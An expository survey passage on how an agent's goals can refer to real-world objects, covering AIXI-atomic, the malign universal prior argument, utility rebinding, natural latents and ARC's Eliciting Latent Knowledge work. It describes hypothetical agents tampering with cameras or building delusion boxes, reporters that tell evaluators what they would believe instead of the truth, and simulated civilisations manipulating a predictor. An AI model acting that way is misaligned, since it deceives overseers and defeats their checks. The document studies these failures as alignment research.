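The difficulty appears even in a world with a single bit. A lamp is either on or off, a camera correctly reports its state, and the agent controls the switch. Three environment programs of equal length fit everything the agent has seen. Program 1 stores a 1 when the lamp is on and outputs that bit. Programs 2 and 3 store a 0 when the lamp is on and invert the bit before outputting it. All three therefore predict the same camera reports.

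The designer wants the lamp on, has read Program 1, and writes a utility function that equals the stored bit.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the weight | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| Predicted report if the lamp is on | on | on | on | |
| Stored bit if the lamp is on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Stored bit if the lamp is off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

The agent switches the lamp off. More experience won't correct this choice, because the programs all predict the same percepts, and Bayes' rule changes the weights only when predictions differ. If Programs 2 and 3 were each one bit longer, the shares would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the agent would be indifferent. So its choice depends on how many programs use each convention and how long they are on a particular universal machine, neither of which has anything to do with the lamp.

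An obvious repair is to calibrate the utility function. The designer switches the lamp on and notes which value of the bit on each program's work tape corresponds to "on". The utility function then uses Program 1's bit unchanged and flips the other two, and the agent leaves the lamp on.

This works here because each program stores only one bit. Suppose each program stored one bit for the lamp and another for the camera's signal. The two bits agree in every calibration run, so a rule that picks a bit by matching it to the designer's labels may pick the signal bit. An agent whose utility function used that bit would get as much utility from showing the camera a photograph of a lit lamp as from lighting the lamp. To tell the bits apart, the designer needs a run in which the camera is wrong but the label is right, which requires a way to check the lamp without relying on the camera.

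A program that predicts the output of a webcam in a real room could store billions of bits, and none of them has to correspond to a carbon atom.

### AIXI-atomic

The designer could avoid searching through unfamiliar formats by requiring every hypothesis to use the same format. Arbital explores this idea with AIXI-atomic, an imaginary version of the bounded mixture agent. Its only hypotheses are simulations of universes made of atoms that obey the physics of about 1900, before anyone had discovered the nucleus.

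In these simulations, each atom is a record with a number for its element and a list of the atoms it bonds to. Carbon has the number 6. The goal then takes only a few lines of code, which count the records of type 6 whose lists contain exactly four other records of type 6. If $D(w,a)$ is this count in the universe $w$ one step after the agent takes action $a$, the expected amount of diamond after a history $h$ is

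$$\sum_{w}P(w\,|\,h)\,D(w,a)$$

To look further ahead, the agent assumes, as AIXI does, that it will keep learning and choosing in the same way. It needs no reward or labelled pictures.

The thought experiment sets aside two difficulties. Classical physics makes some false predictions about everyday things, such as that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. Arbital supposes that the programmers have patched the simulation rules to match everything they have observed. A simulated universe full of atoms also doesn't specify where the agent is or what it will see. So Arbital supposes that each simulated universe contains exactly one computer capable of running the agent, and that a fixed rule translates the simulated light falling on its webcam into predicted bits.

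If someone runs AIXI-atomic in our universe, its webcam will eventually record something that 1900 physics can't explain, such as the results of an experiment on nuclei. AIXI-atomic has no hypothesis in which atoms have parts. It could keep a simple atomic universe and list each strange result as an exception, but the list grows with the data. If each exception takes 20 bits, 50,000 of them take a million bits. At some point it takes fewer bits to describe an atomic universe containing a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam receives. The simulation would be extremely slow, but that doesn't count against the hypothesis if the agent's time limit is long enough.

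This hypothesis predicts the webcam's input very well. But in it, the laboratory and everything else the agent sees are patterns in the computer's memory, and a diamond in the laboratory contains no records of type 6. Only atoms in the outer universe can count as diamond. AIXI-atomic will therefore choose whatever actions it expects to increase the amount of diamond there, around the computer or inside its machinery. Arbital doesn't try to predict what the agent would do, and there seems to be no reason for it to make diamonds in our world.

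Adding quantum universes to the hypotheses doesn't help if the utility function stays the same. The function finds no records of type 6 in a quantum universe, so it returns the same constant $c$ whatever happens there. The expected utility of an action is then

$$c\cdot P(\text{quantum})+\sum_{w\text{ atomic}}P(w\,|\,h)\,D(w,a)$$

The first term is the same for every action, so only the second affects the choice. Suppose the agent gives quantum universes a probability of 99.9999%. One action would turn a mountain of coal into diamond if the universe is quantum and do nothing if it is atomic. Another would add one atom of diamond if the universe is atomic and do nothing if it is quantum. The agent takes the second action, for an expected gain of one millionth of an atom. It behaves exactly like an agent that is certain the universe is atomic. Arbital describes such an agent as caring only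 about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

Today's programmers would write quantum physics into the simulations. But people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and a design that fails badly when the accepted physics changes relies on quantum fields being the most fundamental level. According to Arbital, an agent with limited computing power would probably also run into the problem well before it discovered any new physics. Such an agent would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it might at any time find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. A utility function written for the old representation would then read the wrong part of the model, or nothing.

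### Rebinding the goal

Someone who wanted diamonds in 1900 would still have wanted the same stones after learning about nuclei. They would have concluded that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons. Utility rebinding means redefining a goal's terms in this way, so that the goal still refers to the same things after the model changes. According to Arbital, no candidate formula for doing this was known, even with unlimited computing power.

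The new model may also contain distinctions that are missing from the old goal. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 nuclei have eight. Carbon-14 is heavier but forms the same chemical bonds. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, but a designer in 1900 couldn't have included that clause, and the records of type 6 don't determine whether carbon-14 should count.

Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of how much we should care about it. Someone who has met only humans and rocks can sort everything into persons and non-persons. Once they think of minds as built from parts, they find that a chimpanzee has many of the same parts as a human, but a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. They could know every fact about its brain and still have to decide what they value. Rebinding may therefore require some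 of the judgements that the diamond example was meant to avoid. Arbital suggests that one could still study a formal part of the problem separately, for instance by imagining that carbon has only one isotope.

An agent designed to ask its programmers whenever its goal becomes unclear would need a definition of "programmer". If that definition also refers to classical atoms, it fails at the same time as the definition of diamond.

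A commenter on Arbital's article objects that the whole difficulty comes from the choice of example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, which the commenter considers a dead end for diamonds as well as for real goals. The commenter finds it more promising to define what the agent should do in terms of its perceptions. An agent that had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same method to find the programmers in a new theory of physics, and its beliefs about the word would probably adjust along with its beliefs about matter.

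This is a good argument against AIXI-atomic as a design, though nobody was proposing to build it. It doesn't remove the problem of the lamp and the camera signal. A method that learns from perceptions what words refer to has to determine whether a word refers to the object or to whatever reliably produces the perception, and the labelled examples may fit both. The commenter agrees that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world, but thinks the diamond story is a strange way to describe it.

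### A civilisation inside the program

Finding the right bits is hard even in a program that models the room fairly directly. But AIXI accepts any program that predicts well, including one that models the room much less directly. Arbital gives the example of a program that simulates a large universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves. The program passes the agent's past inputs to this civilisation, gives it some motive to predict the next ones, and outputs the civilisation's predictions.

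To count diamonds in this program, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation in it, and work out how its members think. It would then have to find their concept of diamond, if they have one. Even this would work only if they had already calculated how much diamond there is in the world of the agent they are predicting.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that such programs might carry a lot of weight in the universal mixture, and that the civilisations in them would have their own reasons for predicting. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the idea with a made-up programming language that works like Python, except that the programmer has to type each letter and digit ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. Python has a command that runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest version of nearly any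 long program in the made-up language uses that command once and puts the rest in quotation marks, in ordinary Python. The program then loses any safety features that the made-up language has and Python lacks. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts an agent's inputs might work by simulating another universe, whose inhabitants have their own goals.

The argument begins with how little text it takes to specify a universe with life in it. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule. The rule takes about 6 bytes in the most favourable programming language, a starting pattern from which intelligent life might evolve takes perhaps 8, and an instruction to output the state of a certain cell at regular intervals takes about 2. The total is about 16 bytes, but Xu allows for anything from 10 to 1,000. By comparison, Xu guesses that it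 takes at least a million bytes to describe a situation in which someone uses the universal mixture to make an important decision.

If the inhabitants discover that their universe has very simple laws, they can infer that it has some weight in the universal mixture. They could then simulate other worlds, find agents that rely on the mixture, and arrange for the cells that are easiest to specify to display those agents' inputs. They would predict correctly at first, so that their universe gains weight, and then change the prediction to suit themselves when an important decision arises.

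They also need to predict well only in some worlds. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a version of the mixture that favours them, and that one decision in a thousand matters enough. By concentrating on those cases, they could raise their weight there by a factor of $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

Suppose the designer defines diamonds as whatever caused a set of labelled pictures. Arbital warns that a distant civilisation could make itself the most probable cause by deciding to simulate many agents that receive the same pictures. The goal would then refer to something in the civilisation's computers, which would be worse than an unreadable model.

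One reply is that a program that predicts correctly and then starts to lie should be longer than one that never lies, because it has to include the switch. Xu answers that the code contains the laws of a universe whose inhabitants later decide to lie, so it doesn't need to include a switch. Another reply is that the inhabitants can't control the cells that are simplest to specify, such as those that a program samples from the first moment, long before any life exists. They also can't learn from anything in their world which cells the program outputs. Xu answers that they can send the same message through many likely channels. Xu adds that the honest program also has a long description, since it has to locate one particular camera in our universe, so what matters is how the two lengths compare.

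Xu thinks civilisations with different aims might not cancel each other out. The simplest may outweigh the rest, because weight falls exponentially with length. If a hundred were equally strong, they could agree to each act in only 1% of cases.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, questions whether the civilisation could do the necessary computation. The argument requires that using the universal mixture takes much more computing power than understanding it well enough to control it. In reply, a commenter points out that different algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. But this shows only that such a gap is possible. The universal mixture is incomputable, so the civilisation would have to rely on reasoning about it, and nobody has shown how accurate that reasoning could be.

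Hutter's bound on the total error of Solomonoff's predictor does not rule out this kind of influence. It limits the number of serious errors but not when they occur, and a civilisation might need only one. The bound also applies to a predictor that observes a sequence without affecting it, whereas AIXI's actions change what it sees next.

Cole Wyeth had doubted the argument but came to take it more seriously. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) compares the two descriptions. The honest hypothesis needs our laws of physics, the starting conditions of our universe, and directions to the agent's sensors. The rival hypothesis needs the other universe's laws and starting conditions, and directions to one of its simulations. If the civilisation runs a trillion simulations of the agent, picking one out takes about 40 bits, but having a trillion of them cancels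 this out.

According to Wyeth, the rival hypothesis has an advantage because it needs shorter directions to the source of the observations. Under the universal mixture, a stream of observations could come from anywhere, even the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the honest hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that it comes from sensors attached to a robot or a brain. A civilisation that simulates only decision-makers has already narrowed this down. People would normally assume that whatever is making predictions about the universe is a physical part of it, but AIXI doesn't, since it treats itself as outside the world.

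Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The other universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late time may take a long description. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other computable universes and have computing power to spare for it. Our universe must also be computable. If the inhabitants intervene only at moments with short descriptions, they will have fewer chances as time passes, because there are only so many short descriptions. An agent that has passed through many such moments without interference should come to doubt that anyone will intervene. Wyeth guesses that the universal mixture "probably isn't malign 'in practice'" and isn't sure that the question matters for alignment.

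It is even less clear that the argument applies to the bounded mixture agent, whose programs must finish within $t$ steps. A commenter on Wyeth's post notes that a time limit would usually exclude our universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes so much computation. Unless the limit were very long, it would also exclude a slow simulation of another universe. This makes manipulation less likely, but the programs with the most weight would then be shortcuts of some kind, which might contain no atoms to count.

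### Utility functions on models and programs

In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed that an agent should compute utility in two steps. It first uses its history $h$ to choose one model of its environment, the one with the best combination of accuracy and simplicity:

$$\hat q=\arg\max_q\,P(h\,|\,q)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Then it calculates the utility of an imagined future $h'$ from the states that the model might go through along the way:

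$$u(h')=\sum_z P(z\,|\,h',\hat q)\,u_{\hat q}(z)$$

Here $z$ is a possible sequence of hidden states, and $u_{\hat q}$ assigns a utility to such sequences in the model $\hat q$. An accurate model represents a photograph taped to the camera as a photograph. If $u_{\hat q}$ counts the diamonds in the modeled room, taping up a photograph changes the predicted camera image but not the count, so the agent has no reason to do it.

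The designer can't write $u_{\hat q}$ in advance, because the agent hasn't yet learned $\hat q$. Hibbard therefore has the designer supply specifications, which the agent matches to structures in the model. These specifications amount to assumptions about what the environment contains. Hibbard accepts that the method won't work in arbitrary environments, but expects it to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world.

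In the lamp world, the designer could specify the stored bit that determines the camera's report, and take as "on" whichever value produces the report "on". This gives the right answer for all three programs. In a richer model, the same specification might also match the camera's own signal, so the designer would have to describe the lamp in more detail. Even a detailed description can fail, as it does for AIXI-atomic, whose specification of diamond matched the early models perfectly but matched nothing in the right place once the best model included quantum physics. The agent has to repeat the match each time $\hat q$ changes, which is utility rebinding again. Arbital suggests instead restricting the agent to a hypothesis language in which designers know how to look for such structures.

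Anja Heinisch and Alex Mennen kept all the programs instead of choosing one. In 2012 Heinisch replaced AIXI's rewards with a utility function of the history. Mennen objected that this still rewards what the agent sees, and moved the utility function inside the sum over programs:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1\ldots o_m}u(q,a_1\ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

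A program and a sequence of actions determine everything that happens on the work tape, including events that the agent never observes, so the function $u$ can depend on any of it. $u$ is also defined from the start for every computable ontology. The agent therefore never needs to rebind its goal to a new ontology, whether the world turns out to consist of atoms, quantum fields or something else that a program can simulate.

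Heinisch showed in 2013 that one can convert any such function into a utility function of the history that leads to the same choices. The conversion takes the weighted average over the programs that fit:

$$\bar u(h)=\frac{\sum_{q\text{ fits }h}2^{-\ell(q)}\,u(q,h)}{\sum_{q\text{ fits }h}2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

Here $u(q,h)$ is the utility of program $q$ given the actions in $h$. In the lamp world, the mistaken function that reads the raw bit assigns 1/3 to a report of "on" and 2/3 to a report of "off", the same expected utilities as before. The function that flips the bit for Programs 2 and 3 assigns 1 and 0 to these reports. So in principle a goal defined on observations can do everything that a goal defined on programs can. A history in which the agent tapes up a photograph gets a low value if there is no diamond behind the photograph in most of the programs that fit the history. But nobody could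 write down $\bar u$ without first deciding on $u$ for each program. $\bar u$ is also harder to approximate, because the denominator is incomputable. Even if estimates of $u$ approach the right values from below, estimates of $\bar u$ may go both up and down. For this reason Heinisch tentatively preferred the version with programs.

Heinisch also proved that an agent with a well-specified utility function won't build a delusion box, which is Ring and Orseau's name for a device that changes the agent's observations. The proof assumes that the designer has already identified every program in which a certain action builds such a box, and has given the result a utility of zero. The agent then takes that action only if it does enough good in other programs that fit the history. Meeting that assumption is nearly all of the difficulty. In Heinisch's example, a designer who wants the agent to rescue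 a damsel in distress writes a utility function for the observations a rescue would produce, without noticing that the agent could much more easily save a princess in a Super Mario game.

With Mennen's formula, the designer still has to write a function $u$ that returns the amount of diamond for every environment program, including those that store the lamp upside down and those that contain civilisations. The formula specifies precisely where the goal belongs in AIXI, but not how to write it.

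Another objection applies even if somebody could write $u$. The proposal works if the agent has unlimited computing power and its world is an ordinary computable one, because one of the programs then describes the true world and gains weight as evidence comes in. But a real agent's world is at least as complex as the agent. For AIXI, that could be a world containing another AIXI, which no computable program describes. For the bounded mixture agent, it is any world that takes more than $t$ steps to simulate. No program in the mixture then reproduces the true state of the world, so the agent can evaluate $u$ only on approximations. These gained their weight by predicting percepts, and an approximation that predicts percepts well may be poor for counting diamonds. For example, the diamonds 150 kilometres beneath a laboratory don't affect what its webcam records, so a program that leaves them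 out predicts the webcam's output just as well and is shorter and faster.

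## Translating a goal from one model to another

Suppose a designer has written a correct utility function for one model of the world, and the agent then adopts a better model, as AIXI-atomic does when it gives up classical atoms. The designer must translate the utility function into the new model, which is the mathematical part of utility rebinding. De Blanc proposed a method for small models in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) and tried it on one example.

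### Two models that simulate each other

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the model takes in the agent's action, moves to a new hidden state and outputs an observation. The new state depends, possibly with some randomness, on the action and the previous state, and the observation depends only on the new state. Such a model consists of a matrix $T^x$ for each action $x$ and a single matrix $A$. Each column of $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to each possible next state, and $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state.

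In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Nothing in the corridor is random, so the matrices contain only zeros and ones. Those for moving right and for seeing amount to this:

| Current cell | Cell after moving right | What the agent sees in the current cell |
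|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Left end |
| 2 | 3 | Neither end |
| 3 | 4 | Neither end |
| 4 | 4 | Right end |

In the matrix for moving right, for example, the second column has a 1 in the third row and zeros elsewhere. The agent's goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth cell has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five cells.

To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for a map $\varphi$ from the new states to the old ones. The map may be uncertain, so $\varphi(s'\,|\,s)$ is the probability that the new state $s$ corresponds to the old state $s'$. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility of the old states it might correspond to:

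$$U_1(s)=\sum_{s'}\varphi(s'\,|\,s)\,U_0(s')$$

The map should depend only on how the two models work, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are identical apart from the labels, the map should match their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should match them almost exactly.

De Blanc turns this into a criterion by requiring each model to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the five-cell corridor, one can translate the current cell into the four-cell model, apply the action there and translate the result back with a second map, called $\varphi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse. The prediction should be close to what the five-cell model gives directly, and the same should hold with the models exchanged. Translated states should also produce the right observations. The best pair of maps minimises

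$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\varphi^{-1})$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns. It measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero if they are the same, and infinite if the approximation rules out something that can happen. (The printed formula has an extra factor in the two terms with $A$, which leaves matrices of the wrong sizes to multiply. The version above follows de Blanc's description in words.)

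A simple program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It found several different solutions that no small change would improve, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
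| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

So the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc thought that stopping one cell short of the end was barely defensible, since the corridor is longer than expected, and that any other answer would be counterintuitive.

The simulation behind this translation is imprecise in the middle of the corridor. In the new model, moving right from cell 3 always leads to cell 4. But if we translate cell 3 into the old model, move right there and translate back with the reported maps, cell 4 gets a probability of only 0.36, and cell 5 gets 0.50. The translation still preserves the goal because the goal concerns an end of the corridor, where the agent's observations determine which cells in the two models match.

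### What the criterion rewards

De Blanc's method solves the simplest version of the lamp problem, where the programs differ only in which value of the bit means "on". The criterion does not depend on the labels, so the best map matches 1 in one program with 0 in the other, and the goal of keeping the lamp on transfers correctly.

The criterion can mistranslate states in which a sensor is fooled. Suppose the old model has only two states, lamp "on" and lamp "off", and the camera always reports the state correctly. The new model also has a state in which the lamp is off behind a photograph of a lit lamp, so the camera reports "on". If $\varphi$ translated this state as certainly "off", the old model would give the actual report a probability of zero, and the divergence would be infinite. Other maps have a finite divergence, so the best map must translate this state as "on" with some probability.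 An agent that used this translation would get some utility from the photograph. De Blanc wanted to define goals directly in terms of the outside world because an agent may manipulate a reward signal, but the criterion makes the goal depend partly on the sensors again.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes it isn't practical for large models. A model that stores 20 bits has about a million states, so a map between two such models has about a trillion entries. The method also doesn't cover continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, or agents whose sensors or motors change. De Blanc hoped that programmers would eventually write a utility function for one model they understood and translate it to all the others before switching the agent on. Mennen's version of AIXI needs a utility function for every environment program, and this translation would supply them.

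De Blanc's example, in which the agent discovers that a corridor is longer than it thought, is also an easy case. In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that translating goals is several problems of very different difficulty. Sometimes the new model only adds detail, as when physicists found that atoms have parts. In other cases, many different arrangements in the new model could play the role of one old concept, or the old and new concepts may not correspond at all. The level of detail can also stay the same while the context changes, as with a pointing finger that is neutral in one culture and insulting in another. And some goals turn out to refer to something that doesn't exist, such as finding one's sister when one has no sister. De Blanc's criterion would still return a best available map in such a case, and his procedure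 includes no step for dropping the goal.

### Natural latents

De Blanc starts with two known models and searches for a translation between them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one model's concepts are certain to translate into a model that nobody has seen yet. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables (another name for hidden states). Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whatever Bob's turns out to be.

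A latent variable $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation if the observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, so that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything they have in common. It satisfies redundancy if each observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent.

Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Either of two small regions of the gas that are not too close together is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, so redundancy nearly holds. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region from those in the other, so mediation nearly holds too.

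The main theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. Let $\Lambda$ satisfy mediation and $\Lambda'$ satisfy redundancy, and fix a value of $\Lambda$. Given that value, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so anything we calculate from $X_1$ is independent of anything we calculate from $X_2$. But we can calculate $\Lambda'$ from either one, and the two results always agree. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they are constant. So $\Lambda'$ has just one possible value for each value of $\Lambda$.

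Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent variable satisfies mediation, meaning that it accounts for everything that connects the two observations. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it satisfies redundancy, so by the theorem Bob's variable determines it. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each determines the other, so the translation works in both directions.

The conditions are also necessary if Alice knows nothing else about Bob's model. Bob could choose $X_1$ itself as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, because once we know $X_1$, we can't learn anything more about it from $X_2$. Alice's guarantee then holds only if $X_1$ determines her variable. Bob could equally have chosen $X_2$, so $X_2$ must determine her variable too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

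Real quantities rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so the theorem comes with error bounds. Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before the first flip, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The flips are independent once we know the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority side nearly satisfies redundancy, because the two batches usually have the same one. They are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, where a fair coin flip has 1 bit. The general bound adds the mediation error to twice the redundancy error:

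$$0+2\times0.058\approx0.12\text{ bits}$$

So knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

The bias itself fails redundancy in the strict sense, because a thousand flips determine it only to within about 0.03, so neither batch fixes its later decimal places. It does approximately meet a weaker condition, that one batch adds almost nothing to what can be learned about the bias from the other. In the post that announced their paper, also called *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell reported a proof that whenever a latent variable approximately meets the weaker conditions, another one approximately meets the strict ones. They then found a fatal flaw in the proof. A new version of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with a new proof, appeared in August 2026.

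### Natural latents and environment programs

Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their theorem to AIXI, so we have to infer from its conditions whether it helps to find diamonds in environment programs.

The theorem requires an agreed way of dividing what the agents observe into separate parts. This is easy to arrange, because percepts are the one thing that all environment programs have in common. The parts could be the recordings of two cameras, or everything observed before noon and everything observed after. The programs must also agree on the probabilities of these observations, which is harder to arrange. Programs that fit the same history can still disagree about what would happen if someone pressed the reward button without a diamond, and a goal has to work in untested situations like this one.

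Second, the theorem applies to latent variables that have already been identified, and an environment program comes with no list of them. One could treat everything on the work tape as a single variable. If a program uses earlier percepts only through its work tape, then for any fixed sequence of actions, the tape's contents at noon account for all the dependence between the morning's percepts and the afternoon's. By the theorem, those contents determine every quantity that one could work out from the morning's percepts alone and also from the afternoon's alone. This holds however strangely the program stores information, a stronger guarantee than de Blanc's method offers.

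The theorem establishes that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. For a program with a million bits on its tape, some function of those bits gives the right answer, but finding that function could be as hard as the original problem of finding the diamonds. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a similar gap for people who want to communicate, who would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

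Redundancy causes another problem when the separate observations are percepts. If the morning's recording alone determines a quantity, a utility function that depends on it is an observation-based goal. The designer could calculate the utility from the recording without inspecting the program, but the agent could also satisfy the goal by putting photographs in front of the camera. If the agent covers only one of two cameras, their recordings disagree, and no single value fits both.

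The temperature example avoids this because its separate "observations" are the exact states of two regions of gas, which nobody sees directly. To use the same approach for diamonds, every environment program would have to represent small regions of matter in a form the designer can pick out, but the programs have no such format in common.

Suppose they did. Being made of diamond would then plausibly be part of a natural latent for a single stone. Any two chips from the stone reveal the same crystal structure, and once we know that structure, its orientation and the temperature, the remaining details of one chip tell us little about the other. The total amount of diamond in the universe doesn't qualify, since no small region reveals it. A designer would have to identify the material in each region and add up the results. Yudkowsky's definition also counts individual carbon atoms bonded to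 four others, and a single atom may leave no trace anywhere else.

Many things that people value seem to fit even less well. Someone's pain may show in their face and in what they remember the next day, but they can also hide it and forget it. When someone keeps a promise that nobody could ever have caught them breaking, there is no second piece of evidence that they kept it. People still care about these things, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation for them because no separate observations would reveal them.

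Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that different minds may tend to arrive at the same natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information that accounts for what two observations share, so a system that can pass along only limited information benefits from using it. They point out that babies learn words from a few examples and that different neural networks often develop similar internal representations. This evidence comes from brains and from networks trained largely on records of human life. AIXI, however, weighs programs by length alone, and a short program may store far more than it needs. A limit on running time discourages this, but it is unclear how much.

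### Eliciting latent knowledge

The designer could also try to train the translation instead of deriving it. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a December 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this approach and its main difficulty. In its example, a building full of sensors and machinery protects a diamond from thieves. One AI system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. A planner searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. The planner may find a plan that is too complicated for anyone to follow and that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a picture in front of the camera.

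A predictor that forecasts the video correctly presumably also represents what happens to the camera. Christiano and colleagues want to train an additional part, the reporter, which takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can label training examples only when they know the answer, so the reporter has to be trained on easy cases. They hope it will also answer correctly in hard cases.

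Two different reporters would pass this training perfectly. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened, so every training label fits both. They disagree when a thief leaves a convincing fake, because the human simulator then answers that the diamond is safe. If the people labelling the examples make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

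This is the same choice as the one between the lamp and the camera signal, two bits that had always agreed, except that both candidates are now whole procedures. ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a property other than their answers that would distinguish the two reporters. For each training method they proposed, they tried to imagine a case in which it would fail. They first considered penalising complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain an entire human model of the world, whereas a translator needs only the links between two models. But the translator may have to connect fields to atoms, atoms to molecules, and molecules to solid objects, while the size of the human simulator doesn't depend on the predictor. If the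 predictor is large and strange enough, the translator is more complicated than the human simulator.

Penalising slow reporters fails in a similar way, although less clearly. The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has calculated, while the human simulator has to reason from the video from scratch. This could give the translator a lasting advantage if the training questions require difficult enough reasoning. Christiano and colleagues left open whether it would.

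They also considered penalising reporters that wait for the predicted video, since an honest reporter could read off the diamond's position earlier in the calculation. Their counterexample is a very careful thief, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has worked out that the camera has been tampered with, a reporter can conclude that people will believe the diamond is safe. It can therefore answer before the predictor has worked out whether the diamond is stolen, which an honest reporter can't do.

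In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, because a human simulator ignores most of that state. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, a bad reporter could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after watching the video, then answering as if that situation were real. Its answers would then change with the internal state without conveying any information from it.

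ARC later moved towards more basic mathematical work on explaining what a neural network does, which it regards as a route to the same goal.

### Honest answers and convincing ones

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument about two reporters into a theorem. It defines an answer as honest if it is the one the AI system itself considers most probable. The concern is that a system may instead give the answer its evaluator considers most probable. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label in the training data is right. A system trained on these labels might learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when the code contains a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

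Two theorems apply to systems capable enough to respond optimally, by the standard of their training, to any change in their circumstances. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every such system ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator, provided that the training method does not favor some equally capable systems over others.

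That proviso matters because a method can have such a preference if it examines the system's internal calculations or favours some kinds of system for other reasons. The penalties in ARC's report were attempts to create one. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on answers alone, but training could still produce an honest system.

For environment programs, the most important assumption is that the AI system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues set aside differences in ontology, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in one's own model. The theorem therefore shows that the problem remains difficult even after someone has matched the two sets of concepts.

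Two other proposals from 2026 try to influence which reporter training produces. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model with evaluators of varying quality and tells it which quality to expect. After training, the model is asked to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This may teach the model to distinguish what is true from what a given evaluator would accept. But nobody can supply examples from an ideal evaluator, so the method depends on the model generalizing correctly from the evaluators used in training.

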